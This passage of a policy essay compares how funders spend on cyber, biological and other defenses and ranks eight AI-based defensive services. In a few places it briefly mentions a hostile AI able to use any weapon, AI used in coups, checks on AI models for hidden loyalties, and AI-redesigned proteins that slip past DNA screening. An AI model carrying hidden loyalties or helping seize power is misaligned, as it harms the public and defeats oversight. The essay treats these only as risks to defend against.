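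The essay suggests that Countryland could make an alliance with Stateground, build a wall that people can still cross, or spend the money on biological defense and remain more exposed to Nationplace. The alliance might be the cheapest, though it isn't a defensive technology.

### A spending rule for each kind of link

Each kind of link gives the funder a different reason to depart from a simple ranking.

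| Link between domains | Example | Spending rule |
|---|---|---|
| They substitute for one another | A criminal must hack a DNA supplier and then succeed in the laboratory | Buy the cheapest defense that stops the attack at any stage |
| They depend on one another | A pathogen detector needs working computers and people who will act on its alarm | Fund the condition that adds most to the whole per dollar, often the least reliable one |
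| They fail at the weakest point | A hostile AI can use any weapon | Fund the domain where an attack would do the most expected harm, until another is as bad |

Under all three rules, the funder should also subtract any harm that the defense makes more likely elsewhere, as the wall did.

The link between cyber and biological defense depends on the attacker. If a criminal has to hack a DNA supplier, the two defenses can substitute for each other, and the funder might need to fund only the supplier's security. If a hostile state could disable a country's pathogen detectors before releasing a virus, biological defense depends on cyber defense, and she needs to fund both. If a terrorist already has the virus and can't disable the detectors, another dollar of cyber defense does nothing to stop him, and she should spend it on masks or clean air.

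## Who already pays for defense

A funder deciding whether to spend the next dollar on software or on masks has to know who else is paying in each domain, and for what. Those other funders have probably already taken the cheapest opportunities.

### Who has a reason to pay

Companies pay for protection when they would bear the loss themselves. In 2019, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive told shareholders that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 employees working on it. British banks bear most of the losses from stolen cards and hacked accounts. They stopped £1.45 billion of such fraud in 2024, according to their trade body, UK Finance.

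No customer has a similar reason to pay for preventing a rare global catastrophe. Consider a hypothetical program that costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. It would save the world an average of $10 billion a year, ten times its cost. A large country that would bear a quarter of the damage would save $2.5 billion, so it should buy the program even if nobody else helps. A country that would bear 2 percent would save only $200 million, and a company that would bear 0.01 percent would save $1 million. Neither would pay for the program alone, and each would prefer that others pay for it.

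The incentive to pay for defense is even weaker when the risk is extinction. Nobody would be left to sue the company responsible or collect on an insurance policy, and the future generations who would lose the most can't pay for their own protection.

Parts of cyber defense have the same problem. Volunteers maintain much of the free software that banks, hospitals and governments run. A bank that pays someone to check this code also protects its competitors, so each user has a reason to wait for another to pay. When a small water utility fails, most of the harm falls on the people who drink its water rather than on the utility.

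### How much they pay

No official total covers all the spending in either field, but the available figures are far apart.

| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Information security worldwide, 2026 forecast by the research firm Gartner | $240 billion |
| Cybersecurity at American civilian agencies, 2025 budget request | $13 billion |
| The three main American funds for medical defense against attacks and pandemics, 2024 | $2.8 billion |
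| Biological security in Britain, by the government's own estimate | £1.5 billion |

The two biological figures add up to roughly $5 billion, about a fiftieth of the worldwide cyber figure. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the biological total leaves out other countries and military programs. However, the biological money also pays for much besides defense against the worst attacks. The American funds pay for developing, buying and storing drugs, vaccines and medical supplies, and the British strategy also covers animal and plant diseases.

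Governments can also withdraw funding quickly. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects used mRNA, the technology behind the fastest Covid vaccines.

The number of specialists is another measure of neglect. By a rough recent count, about 160 people in the world work full-time on biological threats to human survival, and only about ten on preventing mirror bacteria. (Snyder-Beattie's figure of fewer than 100 covered only people working on strategies for the worst cases.) In 2019, JPMorgan alone reported nearly 20 times as many people working on cybersecurity as the 160 working on these biological threats. But a field this small may struggle to spend a large grant well, because it has few people ready to lead new projects.

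A simple model shows how existing spending affects the choice. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a problem prevents the same amount of loss. The first doubling is cheap and each later one costs twice as much as the last, so returns fall as spending grows. The average return over the next doubling is:

return per dollar = loss prevented by doubling ÷ current spending

In the table below, only the $240 billion is a real estimate.

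| What the funder pays for | Current spending | Loss prevented by doubling it | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defense in general | $240 billion | $100 billion | $0.42 |
| Biological defense in general | $5 billion | $10 billion | $2.00 |
| Security for free software and small utilities | $1 billion | $5 billion | $5.00 |

Biological defense is a better use of money than cyber defense as a whole, even though doubling it prevents only a tenth as much loss as doubling cyber defense. But the poorly funded part of cyber defense is a better use than either, so the funder would be wrong to rule out all cyber work just because banks spend heavily on protecting their own computers.

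Funding is also uneven within biology. Drug companies and governments already spend large sums on vaccines and treatments, while far less money goes to masks and clean air for a worst case. A grant for another vaccine project could add less protection than a grant for respirators, even if both protect against the same disease.

### Neglect in each domain

| Domain | Who pays most | What they tend to leave out |
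|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Companies and governments, for their own systems | Free software, small utilities, local governments |
| Financial | Banks, payment companies and insurers | People whose losses no institution has to refund |
| Biological | Governments and drug companies | Masks, clean air and early detection for the worst cases |
| Physical | Armies, and utilities through their customers' bills | Spare equipment for an attack on many utilities at once |
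| Political | Governments, courts and charities | Defenses against the government itself |

The physical domain has by far the largest budget. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world's military spending in 2024 at $2.7 trillion. Most of that money has little to do with repairing a power grid, so the total doesn't show that spare transformers are well funded.

Political defense relies on funding from governments that may themselves be the threat. The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds to support democratic groups abroad, has received about $315 million a year. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the foreign aid agency and one of the largest funders of such work. Private funders can make more of a difference where the government has withdrawn, but they may find it harder to work there.

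### The OpenAI Foundation

AI companies and the charities connected to them have recently become large funders of defense. The richest of these charities, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, put the foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity's. These assets include OpenAI shares and rights to acquire more, so their value depends on the company's. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. In the eight months before the December report, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million.

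In October 2025, the foundation pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" combined, Observer reported. The pledge has no published deadline. At $1 billion a year, spending it would take 25 years, even if the foundation funded nothing else.

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience program. In June 2026, Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, named its first four areas:

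- defense against engineered pandemics
- protection of critical computer systems
- the safety of AI models themselves
- AI's effects on young people

He explained that these areas combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact." In cyber, he said, many large companies can pay to secure their own systems, so the foundation expects to concentrate on important organizations with less money. In biology, he favored defenses that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.

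He wrote that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, but he didn't say how much would go to each of the four areas. On October 1, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed his essay as the latest news on the program.

The split matters to other funders because it determines what remains neglected. If $100 million of the first grants goes to respirators, a smaller foundation should probably pay for something else, but if none of the money does, respirators may be the best purchase available. Snyder-Beattie priced the first three parts of his plan at less than $1 billion, or about 0.6 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's reported assets, so one donor could end much of the neglect that is now a reason to fund biology.

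So far, the foundation has announced much larger sums outside resilience. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) reported $100 million for Alzheimer's research and $250 million for work on AI's economic effects. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* (Entrevue) reported that the largest single grant by mid-September was $100 million to widen access to hepatitis C treatment. These total more than $575 million, over four times the first resilience grants.

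Mahajan and Trefethen justified the datasets by arguing that perhaps no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. The same argument applies at least as well to pandemic defense, because companies have some reason to protect their own computers but little reason to protect a whole country from a disease. It would also give the foundation a clearer way to choose between its resilience areas than the criterion of "near-term risks" does.

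### Free access instead of cash

OpenAI, the company, has a separate program for cyber defense. In September 2026, it committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its AI security tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The first recipients are American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI said it did so because AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months.

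For comparison, the US government's main grant program for state and local cybersecurity, created in 2021, provided $1 billion over four years. But a town can use a government grant to hire an engineer, while OpenAI's subsidy pays for OpenAI's own products and help using them. Cheaper access to a tool that finds flaws may do little for a water utility that has nobody to install the fixes. The $1 billion figure for OpenAI's subsidy also probably overstates what OpenAI gives up, since running a model can cost a company less than it charges.

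Anthropic made a similar offer in April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised up to $100 million in credits for its Mythos Preview model, plus $4 million in cash, less than 4 percent of the total, for organizations that support free software. Anthropic argued that defenders had to start early because other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and some might not use them safely.

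Some of Glasswing's launch partners, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, could easily have paid. A subsidy adds to defense only to the extent that the recipient wouldn't have bought the service anyway:

added defense = subsidy × (1 − share the recipient would have bought)

In an invented example, large companies would have paid for 80 percent of the defense that credits cover, and volunteer programmers for only 10 percent. Giving $50 million of credits to the companies would then add $10 million of defense, while giving the same amount to the volunteers would add $45 million. Anthropic could reply that its partners' software runs on billions of machines, so their customers benefit too. It was also offering early access to a model that nobody could otherwise buy, which may have mattered more to the largest partners than the price.

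Anthropic's next program concentrates on defenders with less money. *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, announced free security scans for open-source projects, and models and on-site engineers for the people who protect power, water and transport systems. One reason Anthropic gave was that these defenders are severely short of resources. A charity that had planned to pay for the same scans should now check whether projects still need its money.

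OpenAI began its main biological program, Rosalind Biodefense, in May 2026. It justified the program in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* by saying that people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI covers the cost of access for selected developers working on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the vaccine funder CEPI and SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders.

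All these companies are giving away what they make. AI models can find flaws in code, but they can't manufacture respirators or install air filters. The companies' choice of defenses may therefore reflect their products as much as any judgment about which attacks are worst. The choice may also benefit them commercially, since a utility that learns to use a subsidized tool could become a paying customer.

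Governments sometimes work with the same companies. The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for independent research on keeping AI systems safe, and OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This research concerns the behavior of AI itself, so it could reduce risks in several domains.

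### Whether anyone ranks by irreversibility

None of these funders gave irreversibility as its reason for choosing one domain over another. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework included a test of whether a harm would be "irremediable," but the company used it to decide which of its models' abilities to track, not where to give money.

Zaremba's argument even points the other way. He compares AI with fire and electricity, which societies made safer with hydrants, building codes, insulated wires and circuit breakers. Many of these protections came after fires and electrocutions had shown what was wrong. He says the critical difference is that AI is developing much faster. Someone who ranks by irreversibility would add that the worst biological attacks may leave no second chance. Zaremba put biology on his list anyway, so the two arguments can lead to some of the same grants.

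Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, comes closest to putting irreversible harms first. Its biosecurity program focuses on pandemics that could threaten human survival, and its grantee ProEquip is working on a stockpile of protective equipment for essential American workers. But Coefficient Giving chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and gives no separate weight to whether harm is permanent. Some of its biosecurity staff treat vaccines and drugs as a second priority because these take a long time to produce and already attract so much money.

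No program described here is mainly about preventing a seizure of power, although the AI experts surveyed in 2025 rated centralized power about as severe a risk as weapons and cyberattacks. Zaremba's model safety area might pay for some of the relevant work, such as independent checks for hidden loyalties. But *AI-Enabled Coups* includes AI companies among the possible attackers, so a charity that controls an AI company isn't an ideal sole funder of those checks.

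### The case for near-term attacks

One good argument for ignoring irreversibility is that cyber attacks are certain to happen. Anthropic roughly estimates that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, so a program that prevents even 0.1 percent of it saves $500 million a year. A biodefense program may prevent nothing for decades if nobody attempts an attack.

They also argue that they can measure results and move money to what works. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 hospitals suffer a ransomware attack each year, and a new service halves that rate. Attacks fall from about 50 a year to about 25, and a funder will probably notice the drop within a year. Now suppose a biological program halves the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of a decade without one rises from about 82 percent to 90 percent. Such a decade is likely either way, so a funder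 who sees one learns almost nothing about whether the program worked.

Even in cyber, though, the easiest results to count aren't always the ones that matter, because a flaw that has been found still has to be fixed. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Yet Anthropic wrote in October that the project had not reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

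Biodefense programs can measure progress without waiting for an attack. A funder could check how many countries store enough respirators to protect their essential workers for six months, or how much an ordinary family can clean the air in a bedroom by following printed instructions. These tests would show whether the equipment is ready, though not how likely an attack is.

The certainty of near-term attacks also gives victims a reason to pay for their own protection. That certainty is therefore a weak reason to subsidize a large bank, which loses money to fraud every year and can afford to prevent it. The case for helping a town's water utility is much stronger, because the utility faces the same attackers with a far smaller budget.

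## Which defensive services to build first

A funder who has found a neglected problem still has to decide what to build for it. A city with no early warning of disease might want a better program for reading genetic sequences, but it might gain more from ten extra places to collect samples. Six questions help a funder judge any bounded service before paying for it:

1. Which irreversible attack class does it cover? Protecting hospital records and protecting shop websites are both cyber defense, but only the hospital service is likely to save lives.
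2. How much time passes between the grant and everyday use? For a software patch, that includes the wait until a hospital installs it.
3. Is analysis the bottleneck? AI mostly supplies analysis, so it adds little if a factory, a regulator or an overworked engineer sets the pace.
4. Can people bound the task, with fixed inputs, one kind of output and no authority to act alone?
5. How useful is the tool to attackers?
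6. What happens when it errs? A missed threat and a false alarm usually have very different costs.

Developers often neglect the questions about time and bottlenecks. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange criticizes papers that promise to speed up vaccine development when nobody has asked vaccine developers whether they need the tool. He argues that a tool is not itself a defence, and he wants funders to give defenders early versions and measure in randomized trials how much their work improves. Researchers already run such trials to see whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, and he wants the same for expert defenders.

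### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms. The software clears most orders and flags the rest for a person to check. A false alarm may delay a scientist's work by a few days, while a miss could give dangerous material to someone who would misuse it.

Screening software does well on familiar sequences. NIST, the American standards agency, sent developers of screening tools a set of sequences without telling them which were dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones and was more than 97 percent accurate overall.

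AI opened a gap in this defense because it can redesign a harmful protein so that its genetic sequence looks unfamiliar, though the protein may still work. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) created such redesigns on a computer and found that the screening tools of the time couldn't detect them reliably. The team then helped develop patches, and reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the patched tools caught an average of 97 percent of the redesigns that seemed most likely to work. The team judged this likelihood by computer prediction, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would really have been harmful.

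A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four patched tools on a harder version of the problem. Two handled it well without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The study still calls for new screening methods, because design software keeps getting better.

Suppliers can also check who the customer is. *Beyond sequence similarity* treats this as an independent safeguard, though not a replacement for screening the sequence. If sequence screening misses 3 percent of dangerous orders and a customer check catches half of those, 1.5 percent get past both.

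Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, started worrying about the problem in the fall of 2023, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Developers had installed patches before the paper came out in October 2025. Analysis was the bottleneck in the repair during those two years, but adoption may now be the limit. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or laws on screening. Many other countries still have none.

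Suppose (with invented numbers) that suppliers who screen handle 80 percent of DNA orders and their software catches 97 percent of the dangerous ones. If attackers choose suppliers at random, screening catches about 78 percent of their orders. Better software that catches 99 percent would raise this to 79 percent, while persuading half of the remaining suppliers to screen would raise it to 87 percent. A funder concerned about this kind of attack may therefore do better to pay for wider adoption than for better AI, although an attacker who deliberately picks a supplier that doesn't screen would get through either way.

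### Detecting and treating disease

The foundation's pathogen detector would use pathogen-agnostic sequencing, which means looking for anything unfamiliar instead of checking against a list of known diseases. AI can help sort the results, but people still have to collect the samples and run the sequencing machines.

Suppose a city takes three days to collect and ship a sample, two days to sequence it and one day to analyze it. If AI cuts the analysis to an hour, the alarm comes almost a day sooner. With infections doubling every three days, about a fifth fewer people will have caught the disease by then. But if the city collects samples only once a week, a new infection waits an average of three and a half days for the next collection. Daily collection would cut that wait to half a day and halve the number of people infected at the time of the alarm. The city would gain more from a van and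 driver to collect samples daily than from faster analysis, though it could use both.

Physical steps take up even more of the time in countermeasure design, the search for new vaccines and treatments. Suppose developers need 60 days to design a vaccine and 240 days to test, manufacture and distribute it. If AI makes the design stage 30 times as fast, cutting it to two days, the total falls from 300 days to 242, a reduction of only about a fifth.

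AI might shorten some of the other stages too. CEPI, which wants vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat, and Lawrence Livermore both use the biology model in OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program. Lawrence Livermore combines AI with simulations and laboratory tests to choose better candidates, which would mean fewer failed trials. OpenAI gave no measured results when it announced the program, so a funder can't yet tell how many days the model saves.

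### Finding and fixing software flaws

Cyber defense has the best evidence. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in its 2025 contest found 86 percent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. These figures reflect DARPA's later correction of the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and the average cost was $152 per contest task, not per successful fix.

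DARPA then paid the finalists to work on real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has operated on a much larger scale, and its results show where the work slows down. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source software its models have searched. These were the totals on November 2:

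| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws Anthropic or the firms reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws the maintainers fixed | 629 |

Anthropic reported 3,225 of the flaws directly, without an outside review, so the reported flaws are not a subset of the reviewed ones. The outside firms judged 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed to be real, but maintainers have fixed only about 12 percent of those reported to them. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. In May, it wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

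Critics read the numbers more harshly. The security company VulnCheck counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the meantime. VulnCheck also doubts the 94 percent figure. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they published from Anthropic's new scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and hadn't yet assessed nine. Schneier had objected earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

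Some of this criticism goes too far. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own products, the fix doesn't appear in Anthropic's totals. Companies that own their code do seem to fix it faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's model, and customers of a separate Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is largely because these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

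More scanning may therefore do little for volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle. OpenSSL encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Its team used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. A funder who wants fewer flaws in OpenSSL should probably pay for another maintainer.

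Slow patching adds to the delay. An American health research official told reporters that healthcare organizations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic says maintainers take about two weeks to patch a serious flaw. If AI eliminated those two weeks, a hospital that takes 491 days in total would still be exposed for 477. Patches arrive most slowly at hospitals, where a cyber attack is most likely to kill someone and the losses are hardest to reverse.

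Some programs are working on getting fixes installed. IBM and Red Hat say they have fixed more than 400 unknown flaws in widely used Java software, and they adapt each fix to the older versions that companies still run. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that they haven't published how severe the flaws were or which software had them. Trail of Bits, which came second in the DARPA contest, works with the US health department and has fixed many flaws in medical devices. That project is more relevant to preventing irreversible harm than most cyber work.

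### Four services with less evidence

Verified rewriting means replacing critical code with new code that comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires. The proof rules out whole kinds of flaws, so defenders don't have to find them one by one. But writing the proof is slow. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. If AI can write such proofs cheaply, it would remove the main bottleneck. People would still have to write the specification, and a proof based on a wrong one would guarantee the wrong behavior. A power company would also have to shut down equipment to install the new code.

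Banks already use software to detect fraudulent payments. Newer AI models may improve it, but the evidence is limited. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. One success doesn't show how often the model misses fraud or blocks legitimate payments.

For power grids and water plants, an AI service could compare sensor readings and warn the staff if they don't fit together, as might happen if an intruder were feeding a water plant false readings. The closest evidence on adoption comes from companies that look for software flaws. Theori, which placed third in the DARPA contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators thought their own security staff were enough, and others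 wanted the help but couldn't get permission to use it. A monitoring service would probably meet the same obstacles.

AI systems could audit a government's use of AI by reading the records of officials' requests and reporting any that are unlawful. They could read far more of these records than any team of human auditors. But the government would have to hand the records over, and a government planning to stay in power illegally would have a strong reason to refuse.

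### Applying the six tests

The times in this table are rough judgments, and they count everything up to everyday use.

| Service | Irreversible attack class | Time to use | Main bottleneck | Can people bound it? | Usefulness to attackers | What happens when it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | Release of an engineered pathogen | Months for an update; years for new laws | Adoption by suppliers | Yes | Low if suppliers control access | A miss may be irreversible; a false alarm delays an order |
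| Pathogen-agnostic sequencing analysis | Release of a pathogen that spreads unnoticed | One to three years | Samples and sequencing | Yes | Low | A miss costs weeks of warning; false alarms cost money and trust |
| Countermeasure design | Release of a contagious pathogen | Years | Trials and factories | Partly | High | Trials catch most bad designs, at the cost of time |
| Finding and patching software flaws | Ransomware against hospitals | Weeks to years | Review and installation | Yes, if people approve the patches | High until users install the fixes | A bad patch can crash a system, but staff can usually remove it |
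| Verified rewriting of critical code | Sabotage of equipment through its software | Years | Proofs, then installation | Yes | Very low | A wrong specification leaves a flaw that people trust |
| Payment-fraud detection | Theft of savings that nobody refunds | Months | Access to payment data | Yes | Low | It blocks an honest payment or lets a thief through |
| Grid and water monitoring | Destruction of large transformers; poisoned water | One to five years | Adoption by operators | Yes, if it can't operate equipment | Medium, because it reveals weak points | A miss may destroy equipment; staff can check a false alarm |
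| Auditing of government AI use | Seizure of power | Years | Legal access to records | Only if the government respects the limits | High for a ruler who controls it | It reassures people wrongly or accuses an innocent official |

Countermeasure design addresses one of the worst classes of attack but does badly on several other tests. Payment-fraud detection is quick, easy to bound and of little use to attackers, but it mostly protects against recoverable losses.

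A false alarm from a grid monitor or a service that watches for coups does less harm if the service can only send warnings. If a grid monitor could open breakers by itself, a false alarm could cause the blackout the monitor was meant to prevent. Limiting a service to warnings doesn't help with missed threats, which are the more serious errors in DNA screening and disease detection.

### Tools that also help attackers

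Moulange thinks forensic tools, which trace a pathogen to the region or laboratory it came from, help defenders without giving attackers any advantage. He considers protein design neutral because it makes treatments and harmful proteins about equally easy to create. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* likewise describes how designed proteins could help detect a virus or treat an infection, and how the same software could produce new toxins.

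Moulange argues that even a neutral tool can do net harm in biology, because biology already favors attackers. He could be right even if the tool leaves the offense-defense balance unchanged. Suppose an attack costs $200,000 and stopping it costs $10 million, a balance of 0.02. If AI halves both costs, the balance is still 0.02, but more people can afford an attack at $100,000 than at $200,000, so defenders may face more attacks.

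He recommends that anyone about to develop a technology ask two questions from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. How long would a rival nation take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s take to do the same?

Which defensive services to build first depends on who can get them as well as on what they do. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists access, ease of modification and method of release among the factors that decide whether an AI system mainly helps attackers or defenders. A protein design program that anyone can download and alter is more dangerous than the same program on a company's servers with a short list of approved users. OpenAI vets the users of its biology model for this reason. But vetting also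 slows defenders. Moulange wrote in 2025 that many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company.

General-purpose models are hardest to classify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. A funder of defensive tools faces the same problem and could start with a small grant to a few vetted users, measure both the benefit and the potential for misuse, and expand the program only if the benefit is larger.

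So far, attackers don't seem to have gained much from the software flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck knows of 442 published flaws that Anthropic discovered, and attackers have exploited only two of them. That count doesn't include flaws that criminals find with their own AI tools and keep secret.

### Three orders for the eight services

Suppose the funder can spend only on AI services. The table below ranks the eight by the expected yearly loss from the threats each one addresses, how much of that loss is irreversible, and how soon the service could be in everyday use. The expected loss includes losses of every kind but gives no extra weight to permanence or future generations. These ranks are also judgments, and adjacent services could easily swap places.

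| Service | By expected loss | By irreversibility | By lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching software flaws | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Payment-fraud detection | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Pathogen-agnostic sequencing analysis | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Countermeasure design | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Verified rewriting of critical code | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Grid and water monitoring | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| DNA-order screening | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Auditing of government AI use | 8 | 4 | 6 |

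Disease detection and countermeasures rank fairly high by expected loss because they also work against natural outbreaks. A 50 percent chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid within 25 years is about 2.7 percent a year. If such a pandemic costs $10 trillion, the expected loss is about $270 billion a year, more than half of the $500 billion that cybercrime may cost. DNA screening does nothing against natural outbreaks, so it ranks seventh. The audit of government AI use is last mainly because nobody has a good estimate of the expected loss from a seizure of power.

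Ranking by irreversibility changes the first choice from software patching to DNA screening. Patching drops to seventh and fraud detection to last, while the government audit rises to fourth. If automated regimes never fell, the audit would tie for first. Ranking by lead time puts patching and fraud detection back at the top and moves countermeasure design to the bottom.

Sequencing analysis, grid monitoring and verified rewriting move by no more than two places across the three rankings. Sequencing analysis is the only service in the top half of all three, which makes it attractive to a funder who can't decide between the criteria. But the evidence for it is much weaker than for patching or DNA screening, so she might want to pay for a trial in one city before a national network.

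Narrowing a service can also change its rank. Patching focused on hospitals and medical devices would rank several places higher by irreversibility, perhaps above grid monitoring, but lower by lead time, because hospitals take so long to install patches.

Lead time can mislead a funder in another way. A service that is quick to build is often one that somebody else will build soon. What matters is how much earlier people get the service because of the grant:

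value of a grant = months gained × loss prevented per month

In a hypothetical example, a grant brings forward a patching service by only one month, because security companies would have built it anyway. If the service prevents $50 million of losses a month, the grant is worth $50 million. A second grant brings forward a shared standard for DNA screening by 24 months, because nobody else plans to pay for it. If the standard prevents an expected $5 million of losses a month, the second grant is worth $120 million.

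Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt also emphasize timing in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization in Oxford. They expect general AI progress to produce many protective tools eventually, but argue that getting a tool even slightly sooner could be crucial if it is in place before the danger arrives. They would speed up tools that help people understand and predict events, tools that help groups negotiate and cooperate, and tools, such as automated AI safety research, that address particular risks. Their suggestions include preparing training data, adapting existing models and directing computing power to these uses.

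Most of the eight services are in their group because of the particular risks they address. A funder who starts from a list of attacks will therefore overlook forecasting and negotiation tools, which might reduce several irreversible risks. Those tools are harder to judge by the six tests, because better negotiation doesn't stop any particular kind of attack and could also help two generals plan a coup.

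### When physical goods come first

A funder who puts biology first may still find that no biological AI service is worth funding next. In the example above, AI cut the time to a vaccine from 300 days to 242. Whether those 58 days matter depends on how fast the disease spreads. The table below assumes that an outbreak starts with one case and grows at a steady rate until no one is left to infect.

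| Infections double every | Infected by day 242, when the vaccine arrives with AI | Infected by day 300, when it arrives without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Everyone | Everyone |
| 10 days | 19 million | 1.1 billion |

If infections double every three days, they reach the whole world in about 100 days, and both vaccines come too late. If respirators and air filters slow the doubling to every ten days, the faster vaccine arrives before about a billion people catch the disease. The AI service is then extremely valuable, but only because people already have the respirators and filters. In this example, respirators and filters alone would only delay the infections, so the funder would want both, but she should still buy the equipment first if nobody else has.

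AI can help develop some physical defenses. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* accepts projects on measures other than drugs and vaccines, which could include a cheaper filter or a better way to clean the air in old buildings. Someone would still have to make the filters and store them near the people who need them.

What a funder can give therefore matters as much as how it ranks the domains. A foundation that puts biology first can spend its cash on respirators. An AI company that donates only access to its models might also put biology first, yet do more good by helping hospitals patch their software than by offering a vaccine-design tool to a country with no masks.
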